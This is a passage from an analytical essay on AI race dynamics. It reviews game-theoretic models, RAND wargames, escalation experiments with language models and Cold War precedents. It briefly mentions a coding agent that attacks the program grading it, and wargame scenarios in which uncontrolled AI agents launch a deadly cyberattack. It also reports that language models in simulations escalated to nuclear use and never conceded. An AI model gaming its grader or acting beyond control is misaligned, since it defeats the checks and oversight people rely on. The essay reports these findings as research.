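In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it beats a more capable and more careful team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7, which scores 0.2. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so in this example the winning AI would cause a disaster half the time.

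Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". At enmity 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, as may happen when nobody knows how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 divided by the capability range. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team would have won anyway, which is half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. At the point where the gain equals the loss, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Here it gives:

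safety = capability range ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take every precaution if the formula gives 1 or more. Adding teams reduces safety because each team then expects to be less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The capability range measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If it is 1, a team that drops all precautions gains the equivalent of the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and if it is 2, the gain is half that gap. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for three states of knowledge.

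| Capability range | Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
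| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When capability ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, two teams with full enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five choose 0.2. Halving the enmity lets two teams take every precaution and raises the safety level of five to 0.4. Safety in this case depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so merging ten teams into five helps as much as halving the enmity among all ten.

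A defence build-up would probably change both the number of competitors and how hostile they are. If two national projects that were bitter enemies replaced five moderately hostile companies, the risk of disaster would fall only from 60% to 50%, because the greater hostility would cancel most of the benefit of having fewer competitors.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when nobody knows any team's capability. Without that knowledge, a team expects to be about average. A team that learns its own capability chooses more safety if it is strong and less if it is weak. A weak team can win only if its rivals are weak too, so the danger comes from races in which nobody is very capable.

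When every team's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level above 0.3, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake. The leader therefore stays at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. It could choose complete safety only if it were at least 1 ahead. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a country two years ahead could be more careful than one two months ahead, but it also means that proof of a close race would make both sides less careful.

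The effect has exceptions. With two teams, a capability range of 1 and enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because a less hostile rival is less eager to overtake, so a modest lead is enough. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a range of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

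The highest score always wins in these calculations. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version with two states. "Decisiveness" is its term for how reliably the higher-scoring state wins. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, so both states are careful. In one of its examples, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, by the paper's formula, a state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's would win about 65% of the time, and one 0.5 ahead about 95%. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

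Secrecy protects states only in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate its danger with the 1950s missile race, when the United States believed it was far behind and built up rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

They also considered what happens if the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, as they would if both states tested dangerous systems. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because some of them would only make its enemy's victory safer. With enmity at 0.9 and both states' precautions counting equally, safety falls to 55% of the level states choose when only the winner's precautions count. An agreement that only decided who came first would not solve this problem.

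A state that falls behind does not always take greater risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### A dilemma or a problem of trust

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Many people see the race to AGI in the same way, because each side gains by racing but both would be better off if both were cautious.

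In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose a normal pace of development or a faster one that neglects risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and earn the larger reward. If only one hurries, it is more likely to be first. If either hurries, both countries' payoffs fall by an amount that represents the danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

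As an invented example, suppose the country that wins the race gets 10 and the loser gets 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hasty one. The table shows a country's average payoff.

| Cost of the danger | Both careful | It hurries, rival careful | It is careful, rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If the danger costs 1, hurrying pays better whatever the rival does, and both countries end up with 5 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger costs 3, a country that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too, but one that expects its rival to hurry should still hurry. This is a coordination game, or what *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma. The boundary lies where the cost of the danger equals the gain from hurrying alone:

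(0.5 − the careful country's chance of being first) × (first reward − second reward)

In the example, this is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Anything that reduces the advantage of being first, such as sharing the benefits, lowers the boundary and makes cooperation easier.

In this model, hurrying is the best reply to a hasty rival however great the danger, because both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either hurries. If that harm lowered each country's payoff by 1,000, a country that hurried alongside its rival would have an average payoff of −994, compared with −996 for one that stayed careful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second hasty country might increase the danger, which would change the payoffs.

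They also model a race with many rounds, each with some chance of AGI. Cooperation becomes easier if careful work brings better returns before AGI arrives and AGI seems distant, because countries can then punish cheating. Suppose the danger counts as a loss of 1, careful and hasty work bring equal returns until AGI arrives, and any cheating leads both countries to hurry for good. By their formula, caution is the better choice as long as the chance of AGI in any one year is below 50%. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives that year. Otherwise, it has started a race that leaves both countries worse off. A government that thought AGI was months away would have much less reason to fear punishment.

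Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful that repeated play will lead to cooperation. In the opening game, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible only after Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals. Repeated play restrains a state from cheating only if its victim is still strong enough to punish it, and a wonder weapon might remove that ability.

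### When the danger outweighs the prize

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can have a reason to stop even while its rival continues. The model has four variables. The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the other state. The winner's advantage runs from 0, if losing does no harm, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or extra speed has less effect on the result.

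In this model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, but it takes every precaution and does so safely, so "pausing" here means slowing down for safety. A real moratorium might produce no winner, and real precautions might not remove all the danger.

For two equal states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the other pauses, each state prefers to race unless losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

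The perceived harm from losing control must be much higher for a state to pause while its rival races. Pausing lowers the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win. By the model's formulas, pausing is worthwhile only when the perceived harm is above about 8.9. Increasing it therefore moves a pair of states from one situation to another. The table compares equal states with a pair in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

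| Cost of losing control (safe win = 1) | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Problem of trust | Only the leader pauses |
| 5 | Problem of trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the problem of trust, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. A leader that is well ahead can pause without trusting the other state. At a cost of 2, the leader still wins 62% of the time after slowing down, while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. At a cost of 5, the state behind also prefers to pause, knowing that the leader will.

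Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 30% risk, equal states would begin to prefer a joint pause at a cost of about 0.6, down from 1.6, but they would pause alone only above about 21, up from 8.9. This is because the model, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, treats every cut in safety as extra speed, so a state taking twice the risk is also much harder to beat. More dangerous methods would therefore make a joint pause easier to keep, but they would give a state that expected its rival to race more reason to race too.

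Uncertainty has the opposite effect. If it doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, equal states would pause at a cost of about 2.2, even against a racing rival. A government unsure whether superintelligence was possible would therefore have more reason to pause than one sure it could build it. Evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun might make both governments more afraid of losing control but also more confident of winning.

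Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. These show concern, but they don't show how leaders weigh a catastrophe against a victory, and Trump has dismissed such fears. The two governments might also rate the harm differently. If one of two equal states put it at 10 and the other at 1, the first would pause, while the second, less worried state would race and win 82% of the time.

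### Rivals who can respond

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, each side chooses only once. Governments can change course when a rival does, which may make openness protective rather than dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. There is no risk of catastrophe until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the further ahead it is, the greater the risk may be. If the risk is low enough, the firms always race. If it is middling, they may race or hold back, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China.

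Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but the firms can still end up racing even when that research moves almost as fast as they can. Restraint is harder if firms keep new systems secret before releasing them, because the longer they do so, the larger the lead a firm that abandons restraint can build before its rival reacts. A classified government project might hide its progress for longer than a company that has to sell its models.

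In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), whether two rival firms stop racing depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped and how much each trusts the other to stop. A firm that stops can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If the news arrives slowly enough, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Firms with little trust always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

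When trust is moderate, a small improvement in monitoring can remove the possibility of an early stop, and only a larger improvement restores it. A firm that will soon hear of its rival's decision can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Partial openness between Washington and Beijing would therefore not guarantee restraint.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that depends on how long each has to respond if the other secretly advances. The country behind starts six months back and learns much of what it knows by copying the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so by month 24 the same catch-up would take under six months, and each country would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Under Gan's assumed payoffs and costs, a voluntary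 pause can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32, while doubling it makes a pause unworkable from the start.

A defence build-up would make such a pause harder to keep. If the country behind had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A government that bought chips to avoid depending on its rival's promises would also leave the rival less time to respond if the government broke its own promises.

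People may also take risks because they hate being behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 volunteers who played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players tended to take more risks when behind. They were also more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did, with the odds nearly doubling in the main analyses. There was no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

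These last comparisons need repeating because the researchers had not planned them in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control would harm both sides. Still, players seemed to respond more to their rival than to the size of the danger, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on governments becoming more afraid of it.

### How much of the danger comes from rivalry?

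Competitors can go too fast because they want to win and because they ignore much of the harm their haste would cause others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two causes in a model of three competing laboratories. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. The risk of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the rule.

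Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap between these risks. Averaged over both possible orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The assumed risks and speeds come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these percentages are weak evidence about the real world. But they suggest that governments might reduce the danger considerably by sharing the prize, even if each still cared mainly about its own losses.

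In the model, when one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so voluntary caution may achieve less than hoped. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It does not limit their speed, so each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

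### What each conclusion rests on

| Model | Competitors | What they know | How bad a disaster is | What the result depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Nothing, their own capability or everyone's | No worse than a bitter enemy's victory | Enmity, number of teams, speed gained by cutting safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | As above | As above | How reliably the stronger state wins |
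| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | All payoffs, but not the rival's current choice | A fixed cost, due in full once either hurries | Whether a second hasty country adds danger |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | All payoffs and the capability gap | Any size | Perceived cost of losing control |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | The rival's past progress, perhaps after a delay | Both lose all future profits | Level of risk and speed of detection |
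| Gan, on pauses | Two countries | What monitoring reveals | Both lose, by an assumed amount | Time left to answer a secret advance |

All of these modellers except Armstrong and colleagues assume two competitors. A real race would include several companies in at least two countries, and governments that control them only partly. Whether a country's companies act as one competitor depends on how far their government directs them. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more states in the race.

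Enmity is harder to measure, because a government's words and actions can imply different values. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests enmity close to 1, but his administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests a much lower value. A rival would probably plan for the higher value.

Researchers cannot use past catastrophes to measure how much risk racing adds, because no such catastrophe has happened. Surveys record what researchers believe, and those researchers may share the same mistakes. Exercises and interviews with officials could reveal more than technical tests about how bad the people in power think losing control would be, because that is a matter of their judgement.

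Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is also hard to quantify, and suggest using scientists' confidence as a rough guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so the results of extra effort were very uncertain. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb. Forecasts of AI progress could also serve as a rough guide to decisiveness, although confident forecasts can be wrong.

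The speed gained by cutting safety work is easier to study. Evaluators working inside AI companies could record how long safety tests delay a release and how much computing power safety research uses. Some safety work may slow a company little or not at all. For example, a coding agent that attacks the program grading it is both dangerous and a poor product, so fixing that behaviour could help a company compete. Rivalry would do less damage than these models predict if much safety work were like this, but it could do more if the most important tests were also the slowest.

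Before signing an agreement, two governments could test how quickly they would detect cheating. One could start a large training run on an unannounced date at a site open to the other's inspectors, and both could see how long the inspectors took to notice. In Gan's example, a follower at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted, so a system that took more than a year to detect cheating would be useless.

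## How officials and past leaders have acted

Models of a race have to assume what governments believe about their rivals and about the danger. RAND has tried to observe how such beliefs affect decisions by giving people bad news in a simulated White House meeting. Others have run simulated crises with legislators and language models. There is also historical evidence, because American presidents several times ordered build-ups based on reports about an enemy's progress.

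### Two moonshots

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players advise the president as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that meets in emergencies. They learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise.

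Exercises in this series usually last two hours, involve ten to sixteen people and require no preparation. Rich Girven of RAND describes the players as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, though the mix varies a good deal. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that 17 of the 50 players over four runs of a sister exercise, Robot Insurgency, were current or former government officials, and only seven of those had served as senior "principals". The rest were analysts, nearly half of them junior. These exercises are therefore better evidence of how informed people in Washington reason than of what a cabinet would decide.

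The Two Moonshots players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about China's timetable or the company's announcement. They also wanted it to settle how it would work with AI companies as the technology became more powerful. To help American laboratories, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how to treat China, depending on what they believed.

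| What a player believed | What the player tended to favour |
|---|---|
| The first country to reach AGI gains an advantage | A more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures |
| Falling behind China matters more than threats to humanity | Action to counter China's progress or speed up America's |
| The safety risks matter more | An understanding with China, even if it cost the United States some of its advantage |

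How seriously players took options that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more likely also depended on their view of the first-mover advantage. They could not settle who was right, because the scenario gave them only a reported plan and a company's claim. Predd and colleagues drew these patterns from discussions and did not test the effect of changing one belief at a time. The influence could therefore also run the other way, since someone who already wants to confront China may find it easy to believe in a decisive first-mover advantage.

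In a crisis, a president might not question the size of the Chinese programme enough. At $200 billion, it would cost less than a third of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026, although they were also building capacity to serve customers. A president could start a race in response to a rival's programme that was smaller than the American industry's normal expansion.

### Acting before knowing

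Players were more ready for confrontation in an exercise called Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. In the opening scenario, as described in Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As China starts using the system, the United States loses its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing is responsible.

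Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several thought in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. China's first move in the scenario, repairing weaknesses in its own networks, was clearly defensive. Players who had relied on those weaknesses still saw the repairs as a loss that required a response. This is an example of the security dilemma, although the attacks that followed gave them better reasons for alarm.

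In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted the United States to get ahead of Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They saw that a government could hardly do both. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. By then, a president who had mobilised against China would have antagonised the country whose cooperation he needed.

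Not knowing whether more attacks were coming sometimes pushed players towards more aggressive responses. They found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven other games in which China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to work out who was responsible in time for the answer to be useful.

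Members of Congress played a similar game in 2026, hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that the game was set in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, with an AI agent planning attacks on American ports, railways and airports. The players had to decide which networks to defend and whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it. Afterwards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Michael McCaul said it was time to "gain a decisive American lead in the AI race". The need for better defences at ports and railways would have been a more direct lesson, and McCaul may well have held his view before the game began.

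The people who write a scenario also influence how players respond. These American exercises featured China as a suspect or an enemy. In the exercises reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France instead faced criminals who had exploited a government-backed model. In RAND's games about the economy, reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players worried that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China would cause unrest at home, but that adopting it slowly would mean losing ground abroad. They found no easy way to resolve this conflict.

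A two-hour discussion cannot reproduce the fear of a real war or the months in which a government might change its mind. RAND's researchers also say they need many more runs of each scenario before they can judge which policies are best. A newer RAND game, Breakwater, directly examines when competitors in the AI race would attack one another's AI industries. It also examines how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players will take, according to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

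### Language models in the leader's seat

Researchers can simulate a crisis hundreds of times if language models play the leaders. Such models are also worth studying because governments may come to consult them in real crises. George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a simulation in which an AI played a national security council. The AI offered a broad range of responses, including some that people would have adopted had they thought of them, but it ignored some of the questions put to it.

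In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days, with the same language model playing every country in a given run. Each day, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations: one country had just invaded another, there had been a cyberattack, or nothing had happened.

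All five models built up their countries' armed forces in all three situations, although disarmament was an available action and would have improved a country's stability and influence abroad. In the situation with no preceding event, GPT-3.5 chose nuclear attack in about 0.2% of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did so in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose it about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

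Rivera and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept. The design probably encouraged conflict, since each country had its own goals and some wanted to overturn the existing order. The models are also long out of date. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 is more informative than any one rate, because it suggests that a developer's training choices can matter more than the crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) gave three newer models a harder test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. Occasionally a random accident made an action more violent than the player had chosen, sometimes far more, and only that player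 knew it was an accident.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

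Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened an attack or threat that was already extreme. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal gesture to surrender, but none did in 329 turns, even when losing.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the games, partly because opponents had learned to expect restraint. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios, but the result bears on a race for superintelligence, because a government that believes the contest will be over for good on the day its rival succeeds also faces a deadline.

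These rates don't estimate what people would do. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several crises in which one might have, yet the models used them in most of their games, where no real city was at risk. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, and they suspect that the models learned from scholarship that focuses on how conflicts escalate. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The experiments are most useful as a source of ideas to test on people. For instance, RAND could run Two Moonshots again, telling some groups that China expects AGI within 12 months and giving others no date.

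### The bomb project that outlived its reason

American leaders began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on one. By mid-1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept their research small. The United States was then just beginning to build on an industrial scale. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost around $2 billion.

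In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb, but work on the American bomb did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory soon afterwards. He is the only scientist known to have resigned because the original reason for the work, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. In a 1985 essay he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory was right, some because they hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

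This is an imperfect example of a programme running on momentum alone, because the continuing war against Japan gave leaders a new use for the bomb. But it does show how quickly a government can find a new purpose for a project once it has built the factories and assembled the staff.

The Soviet government knew about the American project from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but it turned its own modest programme into a crash effort only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb in August 1949, and historians generally think that espionage saved it a year or two. A CIA estimate dated three weeks after the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

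The shock led to the next build-up. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. According to participants' later accounts, President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and decided within minutes that he had no choice but to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Soviet physicists had already been working on the problem before Truman's decision, so American restraint might not have stopped them.

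Presidents were more cautious than the Cyber Surprise players about attacking a rival's programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied how to destroy China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action. President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Many of the players, however, had covert sabotage of a Chinese programme in mind, which is a lesser step than bombing.

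### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

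Research on race models has noted that the actual missile gap favoured the United States. Photographs from the first spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, gradually proved this. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high.

The build-up went on anyway. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than the Air Force wanted but far more than the corrected estimates seemed to require. Including older types, the American force reached 1,054 missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union had been behind and bluffing, but the American build-up helped prompt it to start building in earnest, and it overtook the American total around 1970.

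### Who bought the first chips

The alarm after Sputnik also helped create the modern chip industry. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, mostly with company money. The early chips were too expensive for ordinary products, but the Air Force bought them for the guidance system of an improved Minuteman missile, and NASA for the computer that steered the Apollo spacecraft.

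The economist John Tilton collected the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The government's share includes both military and space agencies.

| Year | American production | Average price of a chip | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% |
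| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

Dividing the value of production by the price per chip gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply by making many of them, and the government paid for the early, expensive stage of that learning. Government spending kept rising, to roughly $115 million in 1968, but by then private customers were buying more than the government.

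This is the clearest precedent for a defence build-up that sped up the development of a general-purpose technology. The build-up began partly from a false belief about a rival, and one of its products later made modern AI possible. Nobody knows how many years this saved, since computer makers would probably have adopted chips eventually. The government could speed up chip development because it was the only customer, but in AI today private companies outspend it many times over. Military orders for robots, which still have few other buyers, would be a closer parallel.

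### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace made the best-known case that arms races tend to lead to war. His paper *Arms Races and Escalation* examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied most of the wars in his data. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with a different count of disputes and a different measure of arms races. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them.

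A deeper problem is that hostile states both arm and fight. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs of states are bitter enemies. Sixteen of them arm against each other, and half of the armed pairs and half of the unarmed pairs go to war. Of the 80 friendly pairs, four arm at the same time and none goes to war. A researcher who ignored hostility would find that 40% of the pairs that armed went to war, compared with 2.5% of those that did not. Arms races would look sixteen times as dangerous even though arming had no effect. States also arm because they expect a war. In addition, studies that begin with disputes leave out any disputes that an arms build-up prevented.

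Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to deal with this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by looking only at states that were already rivals. They found that rivals in an arms race were still more likely to get into disputes and wars. This is better evidence that arming adds to the danger, though the more hostile rivals may also arm more.

Work by Susan Sample suggests that the link between arms races and war was strong among great powers before 1945 and has been weak or absent since. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, because they made war between great powers so destructive. If AI seemed likely to make a disarming strike possible, the pre-1945 record would become more relevant. Samuel Huntington offered some reassurance in a 1958 essay, arguing that races to invent better weapons lead to war less often than races to build more of the same ones. But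 he assumed that each new invention gave both sides a fresh start, and those who fear an intelligence explosion expect the leader's advantage to keep growing.

### Where exercises and history meet, and where AI differs

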